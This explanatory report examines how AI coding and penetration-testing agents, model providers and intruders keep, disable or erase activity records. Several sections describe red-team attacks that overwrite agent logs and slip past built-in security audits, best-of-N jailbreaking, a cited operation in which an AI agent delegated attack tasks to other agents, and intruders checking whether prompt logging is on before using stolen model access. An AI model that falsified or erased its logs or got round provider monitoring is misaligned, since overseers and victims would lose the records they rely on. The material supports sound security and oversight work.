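How much the signature reveals about the user depends on whether customers share a key. If a browser service signs all its customers' traffic with one key, the site can identify the service but not the customer. If each customer had a separate key, websites could compare logs and recognise the same customer across sites, so a shared key is better for privacy. On a shopping site, the user has usually logged in anyway, so the site learns only that a machine is doing the shopping.

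Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. A signature would have worked even better for Amazon, and Perplexity would have had the same reason to refuse it.

An agent loses little by not signing its requests, because ordinary people's browsers don't sign theirs either. A site that blocked every unsigned visitor would lose its human customers. To block only the unsigned agents, it must still use fingerprints, network addresses and CAPTCHAs to tell them from people. Signing makes sense when it brings benefits such as fewer interruptions or access to shops that want agents' business. PPC Land quotes a payments consultant who found almost all the merchants he spoke to "very keen" on agents. Operators who expect sites to block their agents have no such incentive to sign.

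When an agent does sign its requests, the site's log includes the name of a company the site can complain to. That company can probably tell from its account records which customer ran the session, but it may have no record of what the agent did on the site if the customer had turned off logging and recording.

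## Logging switches in agent software that users run themselves

People who install an agent on their own computers can usually decide which records to turn off. A cloud browser service can restrict that choice because it runs its customers' agents on its own machines.

### What the tools keep

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's transcript can also include instructions the software sent to the model in the background. If a command prints a password, the password goes into the transcript, where only the operating system's file permissions protect it.

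Users can cut the 30-day retention period for Claude Code transcripts to one day, but not to zero. A separate switch stops the tool from writing transcripts at all. An investigator who moves fast may still find transcripts under the one-day setting, but not from sessions run with the switch on.

Some transcripts last much longer than 30 days. Since version 2.1.248, Claude Code has by default kept transcripts from the Claude desktop app indefinitely, while earlier versions deleted them after the normal period. Two employees with identical settings may therefore have transcripts of very different ages, and an overseer can infer little from the difference.

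Users can inadvertently send a vendor far more than telemetry. Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. A tester who uses the command to report a fault may send Anthropic a client's data even with telemetry off.

According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, its coding agent Codex keeps logs on the user's machine, as well as a history file if history persistence is on. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a switch for usage analytics on one machine or in one profile. Kimi Code, another coding agent, stores sessions, typed prompts and diagnostic logs separately, and Kimi explains how to clear each. An investigator who finds no sessions should therefore still look for the prompts and logs.

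Autohand, a smaller vendor, collects usage data from its coding agent and deletes the raw data after 90 days. Users can turn off all data collection or only session syncing. Pentest-AI, an open-source testing tool also known as ptai, stores its findings locally and sends anonymous usage counts only if the user opts in.

| Tool | Date | Record | What happens to it | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
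| Claude Code | December 2026 | Local transcript | On by default, 30 days | The user; an employer can fix the period |
| Claude Code | December 2026 | Telemetry | On by default with a direct connection to Anthropic | The user; an employer can turn it off for everyone |
| Codex | December 2026 | History file | Stored locally if history persistence is on | The user |
| Codex | December 2026 | Usage analytics | Depends on the setting for the machine or profile | The user |
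| Kimi Code | December 2026 | Sessions, typed prompts and logs | Stored locally | The user can delete each kind |
| Autohand Code | December 2026 | Telemetry | On by default, raw data deleted after 90 days | The user, wholly or in part |
| ptai 1.6.2 | November 2026 | Findings | Stored locally | The user |
| ptai 1.6.2 | November 2026 | Usage counts | Off by default | The user |

ptai's local findings are a different kind of record from a transcript. For each flaw that it has verified, ptai stores the requests and responses that proved it, and anyone with access to the target can repeat the check. The file has no signature, and Pentest-AI relies on rerunning the check to establish trust. That works well for showing that a flaw exists. It can't show what else the tester did, since nobody can rerun an action that the record leaves out.

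### What an employer can lock

Employers can deploy what Anthropic calls managed settings to every developer's machine. With a few exceptions, a developer's own settings can't override them. An employer can use them to turn telemetry off for the whole organisation, but it then loses the usage data for its own analytics dashboard.

An employer can also fix how long transcripts are kept, but that doesn't guarantee that Claude Code writes one for every session. The retention period is an ordinary setting, while transcripts are turned off with an environment variable, a value that a program reads from the session in which it starts. The employer would do better to rely on the export to its own collector, because the developer doesn't control that copy. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the export covers usage, costs and tool activity.

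Anthropic acknowledges that managed settings have other limits. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the settings, so firms may need device-management software that restores them on a schedule. The settings also apply only to Claude Code, not to other programs that call the same model, although the provider log should still cover those calls.

Employers can close some of these gaps. They can require Claude Code to fetch the latest rules before it starts, and to exit if it can't. They can also limit which services a machine can use to reach Claude, so that the records end up in an account the employer can inspect.

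Codex also supports configuration managed by an administrator, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. OpenAI includes audit logs, usage monitoring and retention controls in its Enterprise and Edu plans. These controls don't help the client of a self-employed tester, because the tester is both the user and the administrator.

### Logs that an attacker can overwrite

An operator who leaves logging on can still end up with a false log. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, report that most agents write to a simple log file, which malicious tools can overwrite. They studied agents like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine, connects to email and chat, and can install "skills" written by strangers. They left out coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled.

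The researchers tested four such agents, each in a virtual machine that they reset before every attack. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. Being able to exchange messages with the agent was enough to tamper with the log on OpenClaw, on IronClaw, whose developers made security a main goal, and on NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. The attack failed on Nanobot, a minimal agent.

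Nanobot's success is a little odd, because Pirch and colleagues rate its log protection as absent and NemoClaw's as partial. However, they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which confines the agent to part of the machine and is off by default. If the sandbox protected the log, Nanobot users who keep the default settings may be no safer than users of the other agents.

A second attack targeted the agents' built-in security audits and succeeded on both agents it applied to, OpenClaw and NemoClaw. OpenClaw's audit checked for a dangerous kind of code but missed it when the code was laid out slightly differently.

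A doctored log can do more damage than a missing one because it looks complete. If a client's data leaks, an honest tester also can't prove much in their defence with a log that a third-party skill could have rewritten. These results don't carry over directly to Claude Code, but only file permissions protect its transcripts, so a program running under the user's account could presumably alter them.

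Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the core program running the agent should be able to write to the log, and that the storage should accept additions but not changes, or at least reveal any changes. In their own experiment, they didn't trust the agents to report what had happened, so they monitored file writes and network traffic from the operating system's kernel, the layer beneath all other programs. An employer could also keep a record this way, although it would show what the agent did but not the prompt that led to it.

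### Keeping a client's secrets from the provider

A tester may keep a full log for the client but not want the model provider to see its contents. Elliot Belt (the alias of the penetration tester Felix Billières) treats the provider as the adversary in *Credential-Blind Agentic Pentesting*, along with anyone who might get the data from it through a breach, a subcontractor or legal discovery. Telling testers to keep passwords out of their prompts doesn't help, because the agent discovers most of the secrets itself and has to read them to choose its next step.

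Belt's solution is a program that runs on the tester's machine, between the agent's tools and the model. It scans each tool's output and replaces every secret it recognises with a label for its type, such as "password 1". The same secret always gets the same label, so the model can track it across steps. When the model writes a command that contains a label, the program puts the real value back and runs the command. It then scans the new output, because many tools repeat the password they have just used.

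Belt tested the program on practice machines from Hack The Box, a training service for security testers. The first experiment used a realistic text that combined the output of several tools and contained three known secrets. The first version of the detector found two password hashes but missed the password "s3rvice", because a short, pronounceable word doesn't look like a secret. The second version, which recognized the output format of a password-cracking tool, found all three secrets and redacted nothing else. When Belt added a search for random-looking text, it produced one false alarm and found nothing new.

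Catching three out of three is weak evidence that the detector would catch other secrets, though, because Belt improved it after seeing what it had missed and then tested it on the same text.

In the second experiment, a model read the redacted text, picked out the credential that would give administrator access, and wrote a suitable command with the label copied exactly. In the third, the program ran a real command against a Windows server using a password the tester had supplied, and caught the password when the tool printed it back.

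The last experiment also hid network addresses, domain names and user names. An agent explored the same server for six turns, discovered accounts that nobody had given the program in advance, and kept working with the labels that replaced their names. Three checks of the text that reached the model found no real values. But these checks looked for values the program already knew and for recognisable patterns, so they could easily miss the same secrets that the detector misses.

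The agent was also only mapping the server, not breaking in. Belt argues that the model needs the relationships between machines and accounts for mapping, which the labels preserve. Performance might drop more on tasks where the names themselves carry useful information.

Belt lists several remaining leaks. The provider can still see how many machines there are and which accounts connect to them. A description such as "Built-in account for guest access" reveals what the label was meant to hide. If a tool encodes a secret or cuts it short, the program may no longer recognise the secret. Belt had also tried only one provider.

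With this method, a provider looking for misuse could still see an agent collecting passwords, but would find it much harder to identify or warn the victim. The client also can't tell from a transcript that mentions only "host 2" whether the tester stayed in scope. To check, the client needs the list that matches labels to real values, which Belt's program keeps only in memory. Belt is considering saving an encrypted copy so that an agent can reuse secrets after a restart, and a client could also use that copy for an audit.

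Testers can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model on their own machines, which ptai supports. Pentest-AI (2026) advertised an earlier version of ptai with the words "No cloud, no telemetry", but explained further down that prompts and tool output go to Anthropic if the user runs ptai from Claude Code. A client should therefore ask which model the tester will use as well as which tool. Some of ptai's checks can also send limited information about the target to an outside server.

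### Why researchers publish attack tools

Anyone can download the source code of ptai and of many academic prototypes. Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, examined 16 papers on 15 prototypes that use language models for attacks. Thirteen of the prototypes came with some mention of ethics. Ten papers released their full code, and three others gave example prompts.

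Happe and Cito found that the most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who use AI. A fifth of the papers argued that their prototype wasn't yet good enough for real attacks, and two cited evidence that attackers were already using language models. A more ordinary motive, common to all the papers, was that penetration tests are valuable but expensive.

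The claim that a prototype is too weak to do harm is a poor basis for releasing it permanently, because a user can later connect the same tool to a better model. This claim can also conflict with a paper's own results. Happe and Cito describe a paper that reported complete success in five of ten simulated networks, some modelled on real attacks, but also said that its small set of exploits limited the harm.

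Fang and colleagues, who wrote three of the papers, took the opposite view and withheld the detailed steps from one because they thought the downsides of release outweighed the benefits. Happe and Cito lean towards release. They compare these tools to general-purpose security software, which testers have long published, and would rather reduce the risk by keeping a human in charge of dangerous actions. Their comparison is reasonable, but they aren't neutral, since they wrote or co-wrote three of the papers under review and released the code for all three.

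The argument about defenders is also no reason for a published tool to run without a log. A defender can learn as much from a tool that records its actions by default, and three of the papers suggested monitoring what the model does. It is harder to say whether logging would stay on when the person running the tool doesn't want it.

### Who can make open-source software keep a log?

ptai has several safeguards. It asks users to accept a use policy when they first run it, and it refuses to contact systems outside the stated scope. In its mode for bug bounties, every request carries the tester's handle, so the target can see who is testing it. (An earlier version also had a stealth mode that limited the rate of its requests, which concerns the target and not the records.) But ptai's licence lets anyone modify the code, and someone who can edit it can remove the policy prompt, the scope check,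 the handle and the stored findings.

Users can remove any log from open-source software by changing the code. A law or a project's own rules could require the official version to keep a log, but they couldn't ensure that a modified copy does. If the person using a modified copy also runs an open-weight model themselves, no model provider sees the prompts either. Most of the remaining records are then on the target's systems or with the companies that carry the traffic.

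An intruder who gives up hosted models would lose some performance, since Pentest-AI warns that results depend on the quality of the local model and the available memory. But Pirch and colleagues ran their main tests on an open-weight model, Qwen3.5, and it followed instructions well enough to carry out most of the attacks. The loss may therefore be too small to keep a determined intruder on a service that logs.

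The usual reply is that most people don't edit source code. They keep the default settings, work under an employer's rules or use a hosted model whose provider keeps its own log. Even criminals can be careless about logs, like the attacker who left agents' transcripts on someone else's server.

This reply seems right about ordinary users but only partly right about intruders. One careless attacker shows that default logging sometimes catches criminals, but is little evidence of how often, because investigators rarely learn about attackers who left no transcript. The makers of these tools also don't publish figures on how many users turn logging off. Mandatory logging in open-source agents would therefore mostly improve records of honest work and occasionally record a careless criminal.

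Logging is still useful because it gives better records of honest work. A client can require the log as a condition of payment, even if the tester is able to delete it. A tester who removed the logging code would have no log to hand over unless they invented one that agreed with the target's own logs.

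## What model providers keep, and who is exempt

Someone who edits an agent's code can remove its local log but not the log the model provider keeps. OpenAI and Anthropic turn off that log for some business customers, but both now set conditions when a customer wants to use their most capable or most permissive models.

### What the log is for

Providers keep the log mainly to catch people who break their rules. OpenAI calls its version "abuse monitoring logs". The safety flags in them come from classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. If a classifier flags a request for help breaking into a server as suspicious, the surrounding prompts may show whether it came from a criminal or from a student doing a textbook exercise.

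The usual limit of 30 days has exceptions. OpenAI keeps logs for longer if the law requires it, as when a court orders it to preserve chats, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic makes similar exceptions for its API, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

OpenAI also stores what it calls application state, the data some features need to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. It keeps some of this data until the customer deletes it. A tester exempt from abuse monitoring could therefore still have a transcript on OpenAI's servers.

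### OpenAI's exemptions

Business customers can apply for one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes prompts and responses from the abuse monitoring logs but leaves every feature working, including those that save data. For example, the Responses API, an interface that programs use to access OpenAI's models, still saves responses for at least 30 days by default. Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the same content from the logs, and OpenAI also ignores any instruction from the customer's program to save a response.

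ZDR doesn't cover the whole API. OpenAI lists saved conversations, uploaded files and the part of the API named "agents" as ineligible, and it may keep data from these features until the customer deletes it. If an agent passes data to an outside service, that service's policy applies. A client whose tester claims to have ZDR should ask which features the agent uses.

OpenAI must approve either exemption, and the customer becomes responsible for making its users follow OpenAI's rules. An approved customer can choose a different setting for each project, so a testing firm could use ZDR for a client's network and ordinary logging for its own software.

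Neither exemption applies to suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If the classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review even if the customer has ZDR.

OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring exemption for a particular model if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It calls this Safety Retention. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let its staff read that content, while the rest of the customer's data stays exempt. OpenAI promises written notice in advance, which protects honest customers from secret monitoring but also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop or go elsewhere.

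Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) has broader exceptions. Anthropic may still store prompts and responses when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it always keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It therefore has a record of which of an exempt customer's requests looked suspicious, but usually doesn't have their text.

Anthropic's compliance service normally keeps copies of employees' local sessions, but it doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention (ZDR). A firm that chose ZDR to keep its data away from Anthropic may therefore lose its own central copy too.

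### Why checking one request at a time can fail

A provider can run a classifier on each request, and block the request if necessary, without storing anything. The argument for keeping the text is that some misuse is visible only across many requests.

Suppose a school gives its pupils a writing assistant that may explain a subject but not write their essays. On Monday a pupil asks for an outline on the causes of the French Revolution, and on Tuesday for an example of a good opening paragraph. On Wednesday she uses a friend's account to ask for a short passage on bread prices, and on Thursday she asks how to join two paragraphs smoothly. Each request is reasonable, but by Friday the assistant has written most of the essay. The school would have to keep the requests for a week and connect the two accounts to notice.

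Weak signs of cheating can become useful when combined. If one pupil in a thousand is cheating, and a cheat is three times as likely as an honest pupil to ask a certain kind of question, then after one such question the chance that the pupil is cheating is only about 0.3%, too low for a school to act on. After seven, it is about 69% if each is independent evidence. In practice the probability should rise more slowly, because an honest pupil who asks one question about the French Revolution is likely to ask another. If the school mistakenly links the accounts of classmates who have the same homework, it may accuse innocent pupils.

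Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender might ask all of these questions too, so the pattern justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attack.

Repetition can also reveal an attacker. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If a filter randomly missed one variation in 200, an attacker who sent 500 would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A provider that kept no records might not notice the 500 attempts.

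Stolen accounts are also a problem because a thief who uses a company's credentials looks like a trusted customer, and the provider may notice only a change in the account's behavior. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

Attackers divide their work across agents and sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, taken from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case is good evidence that the problem is real, but weaker evidence that a provider must store everyone's prompts to solve it.

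A provider could give each request a suspicion score, discard the text and add up the scores. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it has some of the data this would require. But a score reflects only what the classifier was designed to detect at the time. Without the text, Anthropic couldn't search old requests for a trick it learned about a week later, recalculate their scores, or check whether an alarm was false.

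Keeping the text for 30 days still leaves gaps. An attacker can spread the work over several months, so that the early text is deleted before the work is finished, or divide it among several companies' models, so that each company has only part of the text.

### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on 9 June 2026 with the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 is public and has additional safeguards, particularly for computer security and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. The rule applies to Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose abilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if people misuse them.

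The rule affected organisations that had negotiated ZDR. Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned organisations with ZDR that the rule overrode their agreements for any use of the new models, with no way to opt out. They could keep ZDR only by staying with older models.

By default, no Anthropic staff can open a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change.

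These limits didn't satisfy many regulated companies, which objected to another company holding the data at all. Some must follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff already have the training and clearance, and recording each time an Anthropic reviewer opened a file wouldn't authorize that reviewer to see it. Adding a company that stores such data can also mean notifying every customer and rewriting contracts.

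Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new requirements, because of concerns about customer data and confidential information. The restriction was temporary, according to the headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. During the restriction, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to customers through its own cloud service, Foundry.

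Forrester raised a different concern, suggesting that safety monitoring and government access were now closely related. It noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government. The match is weak evidence of a connection, since 30 days was already a common limit on how long providers kept logs.

Anthropic had expected customers to dislike the rule. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, it wrote that the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks" that span multiple requests.

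On 1 September Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data themselves while automated systems check it for misuse, and offered eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* attributes the change to customer pressure. The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because the default rule remained. The Stack explains that even under the new system, customers must store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

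The temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with the word "essential". From September, Anthropic accepted that it would keep no text from some users of its strongest public model. It could reply that the eligible customers are known companies with their own security teams, and so less dangerous than a stranger with a new account. That is a fair point about deliberate misuse by the customer, but it doesn't address stolen credentials, which Anthropic had given as a reason for monitoring in the same announcement.

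### Anthropic's rules in December 2026

Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to the list of Covered Models on 31 August, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November.

| Business customer's situation | What happens to prompts and responses |
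|---|---|
| Covered Model, no exemption | Retained for at least 30 days, then deleted unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise |
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 with the temporary exemption | Not stored, subject to exceptions, for the customer's internal applications |
| Covered Model with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer can store them in its own cloud account for automated checks |
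| Any other Claude model with a ZDR agreement | Not stored, subject to exceptions |

Anthropic can change or withdraw the temporary exemption, including in response to misuse. Its filters still check requests as they arrive.

The default rule can also affect work done with other models. Businesses divide their Claude accounts into workspaces, and a workspace can't have ZDR if anyone can reach a Covered Model from it. A testing firm without an exemption should therefore use separate workspaces if it wants to try Fable 5.2 on its own code and keep a client's secrets out of the log. If it does both jobs in one workspace, Anthropic retains the client's data even if the firm uses an older model for the client's job.

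### Fewer refusals for people the provider knows

Providers also use identity checks to decide whose security work their models will help with. A provider that sees only a user's request cannot tell a tester from a thief, so it has to either help both or refuse both.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the alternative by comparing responses to the same task at three levels of access. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a publicly known flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help. GPT-5.5 with access for verified defenders produced the demonstration but refused to try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised penetration tests, did try it on a live system. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and didn't expect it to be much more capable.

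OpenAI still blocked verified defenders' requests involving stealth and persistence (staying in a system after breaking in). A red team that has to hide from a client's defenders may need both, so it would have had to apply for the more permissive model, which came with stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. OpenAI also required users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who stole an account would get its owner's permissions.

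OpenAI now offers this access through Daybreak, its range of cybersecurity products. OpenAI recommends the Blue tier for most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier is for advanced authorised tests and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red. Blue does not change what the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, refuse to do. A self-employed tester who proves their identity therefore still gets the standard refusals from these models.

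Customers approved for Daybreak need separate permission for ZDR. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, has stricter conditions and requires its own approval on top of Red. Requests must come from network addresses on an approved list, which makes a stolen access key much less useful to an outsider. A project with ZDR must also set up Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff, so even customers with ZDR are subject to some monitoring when they use this model.

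Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which has a defence tier and a red-team tier. People outside the program can use Anthropic's public models to review code or find flaws in their own software, but filters may interrupt them when they analyse malware or test whether a flaw is exploitable. Approved professionals are interrupted less often and can also use Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic makes access depend more on record-keeping than OpenAI does. Its earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic now requires everyone in the programme to accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. An exempt organisation can use every model in the programme with ZDR, but only for internal work. The requirement also covers Claude Opus 5.5, which isn't a Covered Model, so a tester without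 an exemption must give up ZDR on Opus 5.5 to get fewer refusals from it.

| Access | Who can apply | What it offers | Condition on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some models, for defensive work | ZDR needs separate approval |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals for authorised attacks and research | ZDR needs separate approval |
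| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with further approval | A specialised security model | ZDR projects must set up Private Safety Processing |
| Cyber Verification Program | Qualifying security professionals | Fewer blocks and access to Mythos 5.1 | Retention, unless the organisation is exempt |

### What each side gives up

Verifying a user lets a provider know who they are, but not whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. That agreement is set out in the rules of engagement, which the provider usually hasn't seen. With a stored transcript, the provider can at least see which server the agent attacked and ask the tester for proof of the client's permission. Without one, it would have to decide from a single suspicious request or trust the tester completely. It would also find it harder to notice an employee of an approved firm who had started attacking other people's systems.

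The provider takes on a risk by holding the records of many companies' security tests in one place. A 30-day retention limit reduces how much is at risk at any moment, but the newest records are the most dangerous because the clients may not have fixed the flaws yet.

The tester immediately benefits from a model that finishes the job instead of refusing halfway through. The provider's log can also help if a client accuses the tester of leaving the agreed scope, because the tester couldn't have edited it. But the provider usually deletes the log after 30 days.

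If a tester accepts retention to get fewer refusals, the provider keeps data that largely belongs to the client, including the client's weaknesses, and the client may never have agreed to that. The tester should get the client's consent before the test, ideally in the rules of engagement. Replacing names and passwords with labels, as Belt does, would protect the client better, though it would leave the provider less able to investigate misuse.

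Some testers will refuse the trade, probably including those with the most cautious clients. They can use older models with ZDR or run open-weight models themselves. Intruders can also use open-weight models, so strict conditions may push some honest testers towards weaker tools without stopping a determined criminal. This objection weakens as the gap between hosted and open-weight models grows, because intruders then have more reason to seek access to hosted models.

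The provider's case for retention is strongest for models that will attack a live system on request, because a mistake about who is using them could do serious harm and relatively few people need them. The case is weaker for a blanket rule on a general model such as Fable 5, under which a bank that wants help with its accounts must accept the same retention as a firm that tests networks. Anthropic could settle much of this argument by publishing how many attacks it found only because it had kept the text, and how many honest customers it flagged by mistake. In explaining the 30-day rule, it describes the kinds of attack it hopes to catch but gives neither number.

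## Evidence of misuse where records are avoided or erased

Investigators have caught some criminals with stolen cloud accounts checking whether logging was on before they used an AI model. Some attack tools also delete their own traces, but most of the evidence about these tools shows what they can do, not who has used them in a break-in. There is very little evidence about criminal AI services that promise to keep no logs.

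### Thieves who look up the logging setting

LLMjacking is the theft of access to AI models, usually with stolen credentials for a company's cloud account. The thief uses the models or sells access to them, and the company pays. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), a report from the cloud security company Sysdig, describes an early case. The thieves had a script that tested credentials for ten AI services and, where possible, checked the logging settings. Brucato estimated that a thief who used an older Claude model at full capacity in four regions could cost the account's owner more than $46,000 a day.

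Amazon Bedrock does not log full prompts and responses by default. AWS customers can turn this logging on region by region. A thief who steals an account with enough permissions has the same control over the logging as the account's owner.

Thieves often don't need to change any logging settings to hide their prompts. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* notes that intruders don't commonly turn the prompt log on in accounts where nobody had set up an AI application, so whether the owner can ever read the thief's prompts usually depends on the default setting. Turning the log off is riskier, because the account's event history records the deletion of the logging configuration. Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* describes a ready-made search that finds such deletions.

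*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a better-documented break-in on 28 November 2025. The intruder found working AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and had an administrator's keys eight minutes later. They checked whether prompt logging was on, found that it was off, and then called nine AI models, including four versions of Claude.

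Brucato and Clark reconstructed most of the attack from the account's other records. They could list the 19 identities the intruder used, the models the intruder called, and the names the intruder gave to sessions, such as "pwned" and "claude-session". But these records didn't show what the intruder asked the models.

Brucato and Clark also had to infer how AI had helped with the break-in itself. The intruder produced code with thorough error handling very quickly and tried made-up account numbers such as 123456789012. One script referred to an Anthropic code repository that doesn't exist. Together these clues are persuasive. The victim's prompt log wouldn't have shown how AI helped, because the intruder became an administrator before calling the victim's models, so any AI help up to that point must have come from somewhere else.

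A thief may look up the setting without wanting to avoid logs. The intruder in November 2025 inspected many other settings, and a script that collects everything it can would include this one. Better evidence of a motive comes from OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program that lets people share a pool of AI accounts without seeing the credentials. According to Brucato, the program's documentation says it won't use an AWS key with logging on, for the sake of "privacy". Some requests in the 2024 attack carried a label that matched this program, so at least some thieves seem to have software that rejects a key if the lookup shows that logging is on.

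Nobody has published a count of how many thieves abandon an account after finding that logging is enabled. Those who do are hard to tell apart from thieves who found a cheaper account elsewhere.

### Villager, a tool that deletes its workspace

In July 2025, a Chinese group called Cyberspike released Villager, an AI agent for penetration testing. The operator describes a goal in plain language, and a DeepSeek model divides it into tasks and runs standard security tools to carry them out. Regalado and Rousseau (2025) report in *Cyberspike Villager* that the tools run in containers, temporary environments separated from the rest of the machine. After 24 hours, each container deletes itself and its activity logs.

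Deleting the containers removes evidence that a client could use to check the tester's work or that an investigator could find after seizing the operator's machine. It doesn't affect the target's logs, because the containers belong to the operator. Villager also gives its operator detailed logs of each task, which the operator could save, and the model's host still receives the prompts.

Honest testers use disposable environments too, partly so that a client's data doesn't stay on their machines. OWASP's standard requires testers to preserve evidence as well as clean up, so a tester who used Villager would have to copy the container's logs within a day.

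Regalado and Rousseau, who work for the AI security company Straiker, warn that criminals could adopt Villager as they adopted Cobalt Strike. They cite 10,030 downloads in about two months and the presence of Cyberspike's software on VirusTotal, where people upload files for antivirus scanning. A researcher or a worried administrator could have uploaded the VirusTotal copies, so Regalado and Rousseau go too far in treating them as proof that people are using such tools in real attacks. Download counts also include curious people and automated copying, and the pace seems to have slowed. During their investigation, they saw a little over 200 downloads every three days, well under half the average rate.

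More worryingly, they found that an earlier Cyberspike product included AsyncRAT, a well-known program for controlling other people's computers, recording their keystrokes and taking over their webcams. This is a good reason to distrust Cyberspike, but it is little evidence of what Villager's users do.

Sophos's *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. It names Villager as an example of AI directing existing tools, but Sophos's responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker that year, a fake video. Villager was available for only about the last three months of the period, and a tool that deletes its logs would be hard to identify afterwards. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that criminals weren't using Villager.

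### Who would keep a promise of no logs?

OAI Reverse Proxy's rule is the closest thing to a documented no-logs promise in the trade in stolen AI access. But OAI Reverse Proxy is an open-source program, not a criminal service, and someone could run it with accounts they pay for. There seems to be no public evidence of how many criminal sellers advertise AI without logs, or whether those who do actually keep no logs.

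Sysdig reported in September 2024 that some thieves steal AI access for their own use, while others sell it to people whom a provider has banned or to customers in sanctioned countries. The theft already gives these buyers some protection, because the cloud company's records show the victim's account. Many of them may care more about hiding who they are than what they ask.

A buyer would also have trouble checking a reseller's promise of no logs. The reseller can avoid the victim's log by refusing accounts with logging turned on. But everything the buyer types still passes through the reseller's server, where the reseller could save it, and the company that runs the model may keep its own log. Investigators who seize a reseller's server should look for prompts even if the reseller promised not to keep logs.

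### How often intruders erase logs in general

Intruders erased their victims' logs long before they had AI agents, and Sophos has published figures on how often this happens. The figures come from its incident response (IR) service, which investigates break-ins for companies that ask for help, and in later years also from its managed detection and response (MDR) service, which continuously monitors customers' networks.

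Sophos' *Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks* (2023) reports that logs were missing in nearly 42% of cases and that attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those. That is about 34% of all cases, not the 82% that the shortened title suggests. According to Sophos' *It takes two* (2025), logs were missing in 47% of the cases from 2024. They were unavailable in 20%, attackers had cleared them in 17%, and the victim hadn't kept them long enough in 7%. These three figures add up to nearly 47%, so they are presumably shares of all cases.

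The newest edition, *Nowhere, man*, gives no exact share for missing logs. They were the second most common finding in its general category, behind a lack of multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) at 59% and ahead of unprotected systems at 29%, so their share must lie between those two figures.

| Period | Cases | Logs missing | Attackers erased or disabled them |
|---|---|---|---|
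| January 2022 to June 2023 | 232, IR only | Nearly 42% | About 34% of all cases |
| 2024 | 413, IR and MDR | 47% | 17% of all cases |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 661, IR and MDR | Between 29% and 59% | No figure published |

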